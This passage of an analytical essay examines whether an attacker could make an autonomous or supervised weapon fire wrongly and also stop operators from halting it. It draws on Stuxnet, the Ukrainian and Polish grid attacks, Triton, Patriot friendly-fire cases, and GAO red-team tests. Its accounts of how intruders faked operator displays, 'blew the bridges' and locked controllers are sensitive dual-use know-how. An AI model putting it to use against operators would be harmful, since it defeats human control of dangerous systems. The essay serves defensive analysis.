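However, Lewis reaches his low estimate by considering four fears: that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that nobody will be accountable for them, and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Hacking is not among them, so his conclusion doesn't show that the combined failure is unlikely.

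Lewis also lists risks that he thinks militaries may overlook, two of which concern operators' ability to stop a weapon. First, a weapon operating out of contact has fewer chances to communicate, and many misunderstandings in military operations are harmless only because people keep talking until they resolve them. Second, there may be no operator to override a mistake. For the second risk, Lewis suggests procedures that draw on data from several systems. These could expose one false source, but they would help less if every system used the same false navigation signal.

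He also expects testing to screen out many problems before a weapon enters service. A typical American weapons programme takes 91 months from the first analysis of what the military needs to the first usable system. This is plenty of time for testing, but it also gives an intruder more than seven years to reach a supplier. Malware that activates only on a wartime trigger might pass every test.

Eckersley, whose paper came out in the same month as Lewis's, is much more worried about hacking. He argues that attackers have a significant advantage over defenders in cybersecurity, and that although breaking into a weapon might be expensive, states and even some other groups could be willing to pay. He bases this on the general insecurity of computers and gives no example of anyone taking over a weapon. He sees a greater danger in the automated systems of opposing militaries interacting in ways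 nobody can predict.

Scharre's figures on software errors suggest that a weapon's software would contain flaws for an attacker to find. Rigorous testing has sometimes reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those rates it would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be useless to an attacker, but one serious vulnerability might be enough.

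CNA itself gave the subject more attention in the 2021 study. Stumborg and colleagues make command and control one of 13 categories of risk, though they do not set out to refute Lewis. They collected 565 questions from documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. The questions include whether a weapon can detect an enemy's attempt to take control and warn its operator, whether it can constantly monitor its link, and whether operators can verify that they have regained control.

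These are sensible questions, but they aren't evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. Many also concern what the weapon itself can detect. If the enemy has compromised the computer that is supposed to raise the alarm, the operator may never receive a warning.

The sceptic is probably right that an intrusion requires rare access, but the attacker can obtain it years in advance and use malware to control the timing. Combining false signals with jamming requires no access to the software, but the timing is much harder. Neither difficulty arises with a drone that attacks on its own when it loses contact, because the enemy needs only to jam its radio, which is common in war.

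## What have attacks on power grids and factories shown?

Attackers have caused harm at industrial sites and kept operators from putting it right, although no public case matches the drone example exactly. People control a power station or a factory much as they control a supervised weapon. Small computers called controllers open valves, switch circuit breakers and set motor speeds. Operators watch on screens and can send commands to intervene, and safety devices shut equipment down if it becomes dangerous. The controllers correspond to the drone's fire path, and the screens, commands and safety devices correspond to its stop path.

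### Natanz

Stuxnet, malware that became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed and can break if the speed or pressure is wrong. An early version of Stuxnet interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, and a later version changed their rotor speed. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the malware in on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop.

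Stuxnet ran inside the controllers and kept their normal programs from taking control during the sabotage. It also showed operators normal readings it had recorded earlier, so they had no reason to intervene.

Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. The attackers seem to have limited the damage by sabotaging the machines only now and then, so that the breakages would look like ordinary faults. Attackers who wanted a single disaster would have had no reason to hold back.

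### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over operators' workstations at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They had been in the companies' networks for more than six months, had stolen passwords, and used the companies' own control software to open the breakers. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute.

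The workstation was a shared element, because taking control of it let the intruders open the breakers and also kept the operators from closing them again. The intruders also corrupted the devices that carried commands from the control network into the substations, so operators who recovered their workstations would still have been unable to close the breakers remotely. E-ISAC and SANS call this "blowing the bridges". The intruders wiped computers too, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls. In at least one company, they reprogrammed the backup power supply so that the blackout would also affect the company's own buildings.

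The intruders had prepared each of these acts separately. E-ISAC and SANS stress that the intruders caused the blackout by operating the controls themselves, not through the malware that gave them their first access or the program that wiped the computers. One group therefore defeated several safeguards in turn, rather than causing a single fault that spread. Keeping the stop path off the operators' workstations would have made the attack harder, but the intruders might still have found and corrupted whatever the companies used instead.

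The companies restored power within about six hours by operating the breakers manually. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who both investigated the attack, credit the recovery to staff who still knew how to run the grid by hand because they had done it after lightning strikes and equipment failures. They object to treating the recovery as a success of cyber defence. The companies were without their automation for almost a year.

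The evidence for this case is unusually good. A US government team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. SANS analysts saw malware samples and some logs, and rated the attack as confirmed.

### Kyiv, 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation in Kyiv lost power. This time malware, known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE, sent the commands to the breakers. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reconstructs the operation from logs and other forensic evidence. The intruders moved through the utility's control network with stolen passwords and mostly ordinary administrative tools, then copied the malware to computers that could communicate with the substation's equipment. The malware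 began switching breakers at a time written into its code. Two hours later it was due to start a wiper, a program that destroys files, to slow the recovery.

In the second Ukrainian attack, malware opened the breakers without anyone having to be connected to the network. Preset malware on a drone would work the same way. Lee and Conway compare the attack's speed with that of the first, in 2015, when about 20 people needed 45 minutes to do by hand what the malware could do in 45 seconds. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in such warnings, but nobody disputes that the attacks became faster.

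The utility switched to manual operation and, according to Slowik's (2018) slides, began restoring power within 30 minutes. If the times in the slides are right, the wiper ran too late to stop staff from starting the restoration.

The attackers also had a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that disconnect a line or a transformer when the current becomes dangerous. The tool failed because a coding error made it address the wrong targets. Dragos, where Slowik worked, later argued that the blackout was only meant to prepare for this step, which could have led to physical destruction. If staff had used manual switching to restore power, as the companies did in 2015, while the relays were disabled, a surge might have wrecked equipment that the relays normally protect.

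This reading is plausible, but the plan is inferred from a tool that never worked. In 2017 there was also some doubt about whether the malware had caused the blackout. E-ISAC and SANS's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rates its involvement as only "possibly true" because the utility had not confirmed finding the malware. The logs Slowik later examined make the connection much firmer.

### Triton

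In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. A safety system runs separately from the plant's ordinary controls and shuts the process down when, for example, pressure rises too high. The intruders' malware, known as Triton or Trisis, could rewrite the program in the safety controllers. The controllers had a key switch that could block such changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

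The intruders revealed themselves, apparently by mistake. Some of the safety controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, and engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware. The controllers caught the change because it had not affected every processor in the same way. They might have missed an identical change in all of them, for the same reason that a third identical valve adds little protection against a failure that affects all three.

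Lee and Conway describe Triton as the first malware to target safety systems "with lethal intent". The intent is an inference, because the attack never got that far. To cause an explosion, the intruders would have had to disable the safety system and also make the process dangerous, or wait for an accident to do so. But if they had only wanted to stop production, they would hardly have needed the ability to rewrite the safety program.

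In the Triton attack, intruders reached the plant's separate stop path. That makes Triton the most worrying case for anyone who hopes to protect a weapon the same way.

### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce heat and electricity. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer-emergency team, covers the farms and the larger plant.

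At the farms, the attackers corrupted the units that grid operators use to monitor and control each site. The operators lost contact, but the farms kept producing electricity. At two sites the attackers also disabled protection relays. CERT Polska concluded that they could have interrupted generation as well, although the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. Continuing to run after losing contact is desirable for a wind farm, but a drone that did the same during a wrongful engagement would continue the attack.

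The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attackers started a wiper on more than 100 machines there, but security software detected changes to decoy files and halted the overwriting. The attackers altered the wiper and tried again the same day, and the software stopped them again.

The attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, became public only in August 2026, through CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers began at a wind farm and from there entered a private mobile-phone network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. On that network they found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The network was the only connection between the farm and the plant, and neither would have been likely to include it in a list of shared elements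 like the one for the drone.

After exploring the plant's network for about a week, the attackers halted its controllers, which stopped a steam turbine and the water-treatment system. According to the staff, the attackers also locked the controllers with a password, so nobody could restart them or change their programs. They gave other network devices unreachable addresses to delay recovery.

The attack took effect at about 7 a.m. but never interrupted customers' heating. The staff began repairs about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings, which removed the password, and reloaded the programs from backups.

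The staff first blamed contractors who were doing maintenance at the time. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks that day, and the investigation took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their logs. Investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a reset, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

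People have probably mistaken other attacks for accidents. Lee and Conway know of organisations that cannot tell whether an attack caused an incident because they did not record their network traffic. The public cases therefore prove that such attacks are possible, but they are not enough to estimate the attack rate missing from the drone calculation.

### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the larger Polish heat plant, where the attackers never affected the machinery.

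| Case | Harmful action | Lost view | Lost control | Disabled safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Centrifuges broke | Yes, screens showed false readings | Yes, malware overrode the controllers | Yes, pressure protection in the early version |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Breakers opened | Yes, attackers took over and wiped workstations | Yes, until staff switched by hand | Backup power supply in at least one company |
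| Kyiv, 2016 | Breakers opened | Unclear, but the wiper was meant to cause this | Yes, until staff switched by hand | Attempt on protective relays failed |
| Triton, 2017 | None, the plant shut down safely | Not reported | Not reported | Attackers could reprogram the safety controllers |
| Poland, wind and solar farms | None, generation continued | Yes, for the grid operators | Yes, for the grid operators | Protection relays at two sites |
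| Poland, smaller heat plant | Turbine and water treatment stopped | Not reported | Yes, until staff reset the controllers | None reported |

Only Stuxnet, the oldest case, has a clear "yes" in every column. In Kyiv and Saudi Arabia, the attackers' mistakes may have prevented something much worse, but defenders can't count on such mistakes. At the electricity companies and the smaller heat plant, by contrast, staff could operate or reset the equipment without the systems the attackers had taken over.

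### How far the comparison with weapons holds

The blackouts differ from the drone example because the attackers did harm by cutting power and then tried to prevent a restart, whereas stopping a weapon is the remedy. Making a machine stop is usually easier than making it do something specific and destructive, so these cases may understate how hard it is to make a weapon fire wrongly and also keep its operators from regaining control. Stuxnet did make machines destroy themselves, but its developers needed detailed knowledge of one plant.

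The attackers' behaviour is the part of these cases that applies best to weapons. In Ukraine and Poland, they made the extra effort to hinder recovery, which suggests that an enemy who had made a drone fire might also disable the override. They were also the sort of adversary that a military has to expect. The US government attributes the 2015 attack in Ukraine to Russia, and The Record reports that Russia's Federal Security Service was formally blamed in July 2026 for the Polish attacks, except the one on the smaller heat plant.

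Weapons should be harder to break into than power grids and factories. The Polish wind farms had remote-access gateways that were reachable from the internet and lacked two-factor authentication, and many of their devices still had default passwords. A military would be negligent to leave its drones this exposed. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland also had days or months to explore systems that were always running, while a drone may spend most of its life switched off in a hangar. But its ground station, maintenance computers and suppliers' networks probably run on most days, and Stuxnet reached a plant that had no internet connection.

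Military links also normally use encryption and authentication, which much industrial equipment lacks. These should stop an outsider from injecting commands in the way the Kyiv malware did once it was on a computer that could communicate with the substation's equipment. They would not have stopped the intruders of 2015, who had genuine passwords, and they would not stop an attacker who sent commands from a compromised ground station.

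Regaining control of a drone is harder than regaining control of a plant, because operators can't reach the drone in flight. CISA advises plants to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". At a substation, that plan can rely on people who know how to operate the switches by hand, but a drone would need an onboard equivalent, perhaps a hardware interlock.

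Operators would probably also regain control too late. The utility in Kyiv needed up to 30 minutes to begin restoring power, which counts as a fast recovery, but the 50 drones in the earlier example fired everything they had in three minutes.

The utility could also undo almost all of the harm to its customers by restoring power. Most lost light and heating for a few hours, and the companies could replace the damaged equipment, even if that took a year. But if a drone has fired on a friendly convoy, regaining control of it can save only the people it has not yet attacked.

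## Has this happened to a weapon?

None of the incidents described below clearly shows one attack that both caused a wrongful engagement and kept the operators from stopping it, but parts of this have happened separately. Air defences have shot down friendly aircraft with no attacker involved. Hackers and jammers have interfered with military drones without making them fire at the wrong target. Official testers have taken control of American weapon systems without the operators noticing.

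### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The battery's software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have been a proper target. The system that identifies friendly aircraft should have corrected the mistake, but it also failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required a person's approval to fire, and the operator approved.

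Scharre counts three separate failures, by the software, the identification system and the operator. But the operator's failure depended on the software's, because the operator was relying on the software's label. An internal Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Army researchers call this uncritical trust in a machine's output automation bias. An analyst who multiplied the software's error rate by the operator's would have wrongly treated the two failures as independent, as the analyst in the drone example did.

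After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements. On 2 April, this precaution contributed to the accident described earlier, in which a battery fired at a nonexistent missile and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre, bringing the battery from standby to "ready" was enough to make it fire. The false track may have come from interference between radars that crews had set up in a non-standard arrangement. Investigators could not explain why the Patriot missile hit the F/A-18, which may just have been nearby when the missile began searching for a target with its own seeker.

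The crews could halt their batteries after both shootdowns because their controls still worked and they learned what they had hit. The Patriot had no sensors that could detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft, so people had to tell the crews. An attacker who wanted the firing to continue would have had to block these reports as well as the controls.

The two shootdowns were among the Patriots' 11 engagements in the campaign, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. The rate per opportunity was tiny, since 60 batteries operated alongside coalition aircraft that flew 41,000 sorties. A pilot deciding whether to fly near a Patriot needs that lower rate, but a crew about to fire needs the 18%, because it shows how often such a shot turned out to be wrong.

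Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. He doubts that the rare conditions behind the F/A-18 accident would have recurred, but the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew could have happened again whenever a similar aircraft flew past and its identification signal didn't get through. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

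The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, and nobody died. This is not a way to plan to stop a Patriot, but it would have worked even if malware had taken over the whole battery, because it did not depend on anything inside the battery.

### Other wrongful firings without an attacker

A similar mistake happened on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship's identification system had malfunctioned, and a new shift of operators had come on duty without knowing this. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, although other information should have shown that they were friendly.

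Here the machine failed to label the jets as friends and people drew the wrong conclusion, whereas in the Tornado case the machine itself wrongly labelled the aircraft as an enemy. Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose. They also blamed rushed training, failed equipment and a pattern of miscommunication, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Commanders understood what was about to happen too late to prevent it.

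The second missile deactivated before it reached the other jet. If the crew ordered this, they still had a working way to stop a missile in flight after the first one had hit. The drone in the opening example would need something similar to save a convoy after launch.

The accident also suggests that an enemy could mislead a crew simply by disabling the ship's identification system just before a shift change, without creating any false targets. This would work only if the crew did not know the system was down, and in most cases they would probably find out.

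In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were dealing with Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, a crewed fighter. If they were right, a pilot was flying the aircraft responsible, so this was not simply another failure of an automated missile battery.

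The deadliest accident in this section happened in October 2007, when a South African anti-aircraft gun with two 35 mm barrels fired on friendly troops during an exercise at Lohatlha and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports described a computerised weapon that swung around wildly and emptied its magazines while an officer tried and failed to stop it. Later accounts described a single short burst that hit the soldiers at a neighbouring gun, and the official explanation was a mechanical fault.

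If the early reports were right, the gun's aiming and the means of stopping it both failed, though no attacker caused this. If the later accounts are right, as seems more likely, the burst was probably over before anyone could have pressed a button, so even a perfect override would not have saved the soldiers. A mechanical stop that kept the barrels from pointing at neighbouring guns might have saved them, provided that the same fault did not break it.

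### Intrusions and interference without a confirmed wrongful firing

In September 2011, the US Air Force found malware at Creech air base in Nevada, where crews remotely fly armed Predator and Reaper drones over other countries. Journalists reported that the drones' cockpits were infected with a keylogger, a program that records what people type. The Air Force said the malware was designed to steal passwords and had arrived on portable hard drives. It also said that the malware had infected a support network separate from the flight controls, and that crews had never lost control of an aircraft.

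The Air Force confirmed the infection, but there is no evidence that anyone was trying to affect the drones. The incident still matters because it shows that ordinary malware can get close to a ground station. A stolen password could help an attacker send false orders from the real controls, as in the compromised ground station described earlier. The Air Force's account depends on the two networks being separate, which outsiders could not check.

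Three months later, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth drone that had been spying on the country. An Iranian engineer told a newspaper that Iranian forces had jammed the drone's communications link and then fed it false navigation signals, so it landed in Iran while its software calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan. American officials acknowledged the loss but blamed a malfunction.

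If the engineer was right, Iran used the same combination of jamming and false position data that could make an armed drone attack the wrong place. University of Texas researchers showed in 2012 that this is possible in principle, when they used false GPS signals to make a small civilian helicopter drone descend. But that drone used the open civilian signal, while military receivers can use an encrypted one that is much harder to fake. The loss is certain, but Iran's explanation of it is plausible but unproven. Each government also had a reason to prefer its own version, because a successful attack would bring Iran prestige and embarrass the United States.

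The most alarming claim, and the least well supported, comes from a German trade magazine. In July 2015, it reported that a German Patriot battery stationed in Turkey had carried out "unexplained" commands, supposedly from hackers. The magazine did not say what the commands were or how the hackers had got in, and by its own account the battery fired no missiles. The German defence ministry said it had no evidence of such an incident and considered it extremely unlikely. Without logs, a named witness or a description of what the battery did, we can't conclude anything from the story about how easy a Patriot is to hack.

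The war in Ukraine provides far more cases, and electronic warfare certainly diverts drones there. Both armies jam control links and satellite navigation on a huge scale. Ukrainian forces also send out false navigation signals to lead Russian attack drones off course, and since 2024 many such drones have strayed into Belarus. The reason a particular drone went astray is much harder to establish. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, the head of the Belarusian general staff said that jamming had sent drones off course, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate.

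A diverted attack drone can come close to the combined failure. If false signals make it crash into an apartment block instead of an oil depot, interference has caused an unintended engagement. The people who launched it usually cannot call it back, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates often has no link for recalling it, so the false signals have not disabled one. Jamming can cut the link to a remotely piloted drone, but the drone then usually crashes or drifts and does not look for new targets. That is changing as both sides adopt drones that can finish an attack without a link.

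### What official testers achieved

An enemy would not report its attacks on American weapons, but military testers can try such attacks and report the results. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the results of tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017.

One team of two people got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are not a useful measure, because a determined enemy could spend months or years attacking a system. Still, these testers did not need long, and they mostly used simple or moderately advanced techniques. Several systems still had the default passwords for their commercial software, which the testers could look up on the internet.

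One team of testers took over the operators' terminals. They could see what the operators saw in real time, manipulate the system and watch how the operators responded. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. An attacker with the same access could have shown something more believable. The first team controlled the display and the controls, which are most of what the operator in the drone example needs to notice a wrongful engagement and stop it.

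GAO also reviewed what the operators noticed, which was often nothing:

- One team worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone detecting it.
- Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected.
- A third team rebooted a system so that it briefly could not do its job. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.
- On one system, the software for detecting intruders correctly flagged the testers, but it displayed a red warning all the time, so the operators had learned to ignore it.
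- Several systems recorded the intrusion in logs that nobody read.

Noticing the attack did not always help. One group of operators spotted the testers breaking in and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another test, the operators needed outside help to restore their system. The fleet of 50 drones fired everything it had in three minutes, and such help takes far longer than that to arrive.

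Some teams got in through flaws that the weapon's managers already knew about. On one system, only 1 of 20 previously reported vulnerabilities had been fixed. Officials said they had found a solution but for some reason it was never put in place, and they blamed a contractor.

These findings are the strongest public evidence that an attacker could shut operators out of an American weapon system, but none of the examples GAO published involved a weapon firing. GAO uses "weapon systems" for all large acquisition programmes, including radios and satellites, so the system that testers took over in a day may not have been able to fire at all. GAO also warns that each example applies to one system and that its developers may have fixed the flaws before it entered service. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not people with physical access to it.

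The tests may have understated the danger in other ways. Most lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers could not attack one contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon depended on it. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts and generally left out specialised components such as industrial controllers. They therefore mostly missed attacks through suppliers, which are one of the more likely ways to corrupt both the fire path and the stop path.

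Many of the programme officials GAO met believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the tests as unrealistic because the testers had received inside information about the design. Test organisations and National Security Agency officials replied that this information stood in for the time and money a real enemy would have. Their answer is convincing for a state that can spend years studying a weapon, but less so for a small group with a few weeks and no source inside the programme.

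These results are dated because the Pentagon began requiring more security in new weapons in 2014, too late to affect most of these designs. Progress was uneven, and in 2021 federal auditors still found weapons contracts that left out cybersecurity requirements. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size.

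### The Army's new command network

A more recent warning concerns Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, a network that gives American soldiers and commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. The defence company Anduril leads its development, with Palantir and others as partners. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo of 5 September 2025 that it should be treated as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, describes the memo.

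Chiulli found that any authorised user, whatever their clearance, could reach all the applications and data, and that nothing logged what they did. The network also hosted outside companies' software that the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed review. Chiulli thought an enemy was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access".

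NGC2 helps direct weapons but is not a weapon itself. In a live-fire exercise that Anduril described later that month, soldiers used the new software to fire 26 missions with howitzers. A command network like this could be a shared element, because commanders may rely on the same picture to spot mistakes that the guns rely on for targeting. An intruder who could change the positions it shows for friendly troops might both cause a wrongful engagement and hide it.

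The reported flaws do not establish that anyone could have done this. The complaint about access mainly concerned users reading and misusing secret information, and changing a position on the map may require other privileges. A howitzer's crew could also hold their fire if they recognised the target coordinates as those of their own side. Uncrewed weapons directed by the same network would not have that protection.

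Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that the problems had already been addressed. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the assessment as part of a process for finding and reducing such risks. Finding the flaws early counts partly in the Army's favour, since prototypes are assessed to reveal them. But soldiers were using the software to fire live shells within weeks of the memo, if not before it.

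By August 2026, the network had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters that every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews before it enters use, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). They also said Army Cyber Command had been testing the network's defences for the past year. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

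Isolation like this could prevent the common-mode failure if it cut off malicious software before a weapon fired. But it might also remove an application the operators need. If that application showed the positions of friendly troops, the guns might keep working while the operators lost their best way to see a mistake. A military would have to decide in advance whether the weapons that depend on an application should stop when the network isolates it.

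Connectivity problems also cut some soldiers off from parts of the network during the exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. A map drawn by hand from radio reports is slower and less accurate than a tablet, but it does not change when someone corrupts the software, so it may be worth keeping to help soldiers notice a false picture.

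### The drone boats

In 2025, uncrewed US Navy boats had two accidents off California. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received "an inadvertent command" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

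In the second accident, in July, a drone boat stopped unexpectedly during a test, and another drone boat ran into it at speed while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The boats were built by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Video of the collision shows the moving boat riding up over the other's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025).

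TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project* carries a Reuters investigation of both accidents. A single anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software meant to steer them. The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied such software. Neither the Navy nor the boats' builders would discuss the causes.

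Neither accident involved a weapon or, as far as anyone has reported, an attacker. But if an ordinary fault can send a start command, an intruder might be able to send one too. The June accident also complicates Scharre's argument that operators are safer close to the machine, because being close helps only if they can reach the off switch safely and in time. The captain was close enough to touch the towline, which put the captain in danger before there was any chance to intervene.

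The July collision may also show how one failure can distract people from another. The officials were dealing with a stopped boat when the second boat hit it. It isn't clear whether anyone tried to stop the second boat, or could have. But an attacker could create this kind of distraction deliberately, by disabling one drone to occupy its supervisors while another attacks the wrong target.

### Why public cases may be missing

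The Navy would not tell DefenseScoop whether the "inadvertent command" of June 2025 came from a person or a malfunction. Militaries are likely to be even more secretive about a successful attack on an armed weapon, because admitting one would show enemies that the method works and might alarm allies who had bought the same weapon. GAO left out the names of the systems it reviewed and the details of their flaws so that it could publish its findings, and offered Congress a classified briefing.

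The attacker usually has a reason to stay quiet too. Once the victim discovers how an intruder got in, engineers can fix the vulnerability, and the attacker loses access that may have taken years to prepare. This is also a reason to save such an attack for a major war. Iran's claim about the RQ-170 shows that some attackers do want publicity, but Iran already had the drone and could gain little by hiding it.

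The victim may not know that an attack has happened. When the testers rebooted a system, its operators took the attack for a routine crash, and Polish engineers first blamed contractors when attackers shut down their heat plant. UNIDIR points out that many components in a complex system depend on the same things, so it may be unclear which one caused a failure. If malware made a Patriot fire at a false track and then erased itself, investigators might well blame electromagnetic interference, as they did in 2003. The same evidence could fit both explanations, though this is no reason to suspect sabotage in 2003.

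A wrongful engagement is harder to hide than its cause. CENTCOM announced the loss of the three F-15Es within a day, because an air force cannot easily conceal missing jets. The Navy took about a year to publish its investigation of the Gettysburg, and it redacted parts of it. The public might therefore hear about a combined failure but mistake it for ordinary friendly fire. Strikes on enemy or civilian targets in a remote area might never become public.

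How much the lack of public reports tells us depends on how likely such an attack would be to become known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attack has a 1 in 5 chance of being publicly recognised. After one attack, we would hear nothing 4 times in 5. After three, we would hear about none of them roughly half the time. If the chance were 9 in 10 instead, one attack would stay hidden only 1 time in 10, and the lack of reports would be good evidence that none had happened. Both sides have a lot to hide, so the lower figure seems closer to the truth.

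Even reliable evidence that no such attack had occurred would be little help in predicting future ones, because attackers have had few suitable weapons to target. The supervised weapons Scharre knew of in 2016 still had crews nearby, so a good safety record from those years would mostly cover weapons that someone could switch off by hand.

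## What should a weapon do when it loses contact with its operators?

A weapon that loses contact should usually attack only targets that people have already approved, although this lets an enemy neutralise much of a force just by jamming its radios. Scharre describes a fail-safe setting that is stricter than the fail-dangerous and fail-deadly ones mentioned earlier. A fail-safe weapon may still strike approved targets, as a cruise missile does today, but may defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a fail-deadly one may attack new targets too.

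Suppose an enemy jams the link to an armed drone that is watching a road, and the drone's software wrongly marks a friendly truck as hostile. The table shows what the drone would do under each setting.

| Situation | Fail-safe | Fail-dangerous | Fail-deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the truck after the jamming starts | Holds fire | Holds fire | Attacks the truck |
| Soldiers in the truck then shoot at the drone | Uses non-lethal defences | May fire back | Fires back |
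| Operator approved the truck by mistake before the jamming | Attacks the truck | Attacks the truck | Attacks the truck |

The scenario in the second row could easily happen. Soldiers who see an unresponsive drone circling above them may well shoot at it, and a fail-dangerous drone could then treat them as attackers.

In the last row, the operator may realise the mistake seconds later and find that the link is down. A stricter setting would cancel every approval as soon as the drone lost contact. In one passage, Scharre uses "fail-safe" for a weapon that halts its engagements. But under that setting, an enemy could save a radar from a drone already on its way by switching on a jammer.

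### What a jammer can achieve

An enemy can remove human control of a fail-deadly drone by jamming its link, without breaking into any computer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 20 of the vehicles the software marks as hostile is actually friendly, and that an operator catches 9 in 10 of these mistakes. While the link works, the drone wrongly attacks 1 in 200 of the marked vehicles. Jamming stops the operator from catching mistakes, so the rate rises tenfold to 1 in 20, even though the software makes no more errors than before.

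With a fail-safe drone, the same jammer prevents these attacks but also protects the enemy's vehicles. This matters most for drones that hunt moving targets, since operators can approve few such targets in advance. An enemy who keeps a jammer running along a supply road could make 50 of these drones nearly useless there.

Scharre accepts that a fail-deadly setting may sometimes be less risky for friendly forces overall. For example, if jamming stopped drones from defending a base against missiles, an enemy could jam them just before launching a salvo and kill people on the base. The case for letting these drones keep firing after they lose contact is much stronger than for drones that hunt trucks, because few friendly objects look like an incoming missile. The Patriot shootdowns show, however, that friendly aircraft can still be mistaken for one.

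In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre described a similar conflict over nuclear weapons, the "always/never dilemma". A government wants the weapons always to work when it gives a valid order and never to work otherwise, but safeguards against a wrongful launch can also obstruct an authorised one. A military choosing a lost-link setting faces the same problem on a smaller scale, except that its enemy can choose when to cut the link.

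### Permission that expires

An ordinary override works only if the stop command reaches the weapon. A weapon could instead be designed to fire only while it keeps receiving permission. For example, the ground station might send a drone a coded message that allows it to fire for the next minute, then send a new one before the minute is up. If no new message arrives, the drone has to hold its fire.

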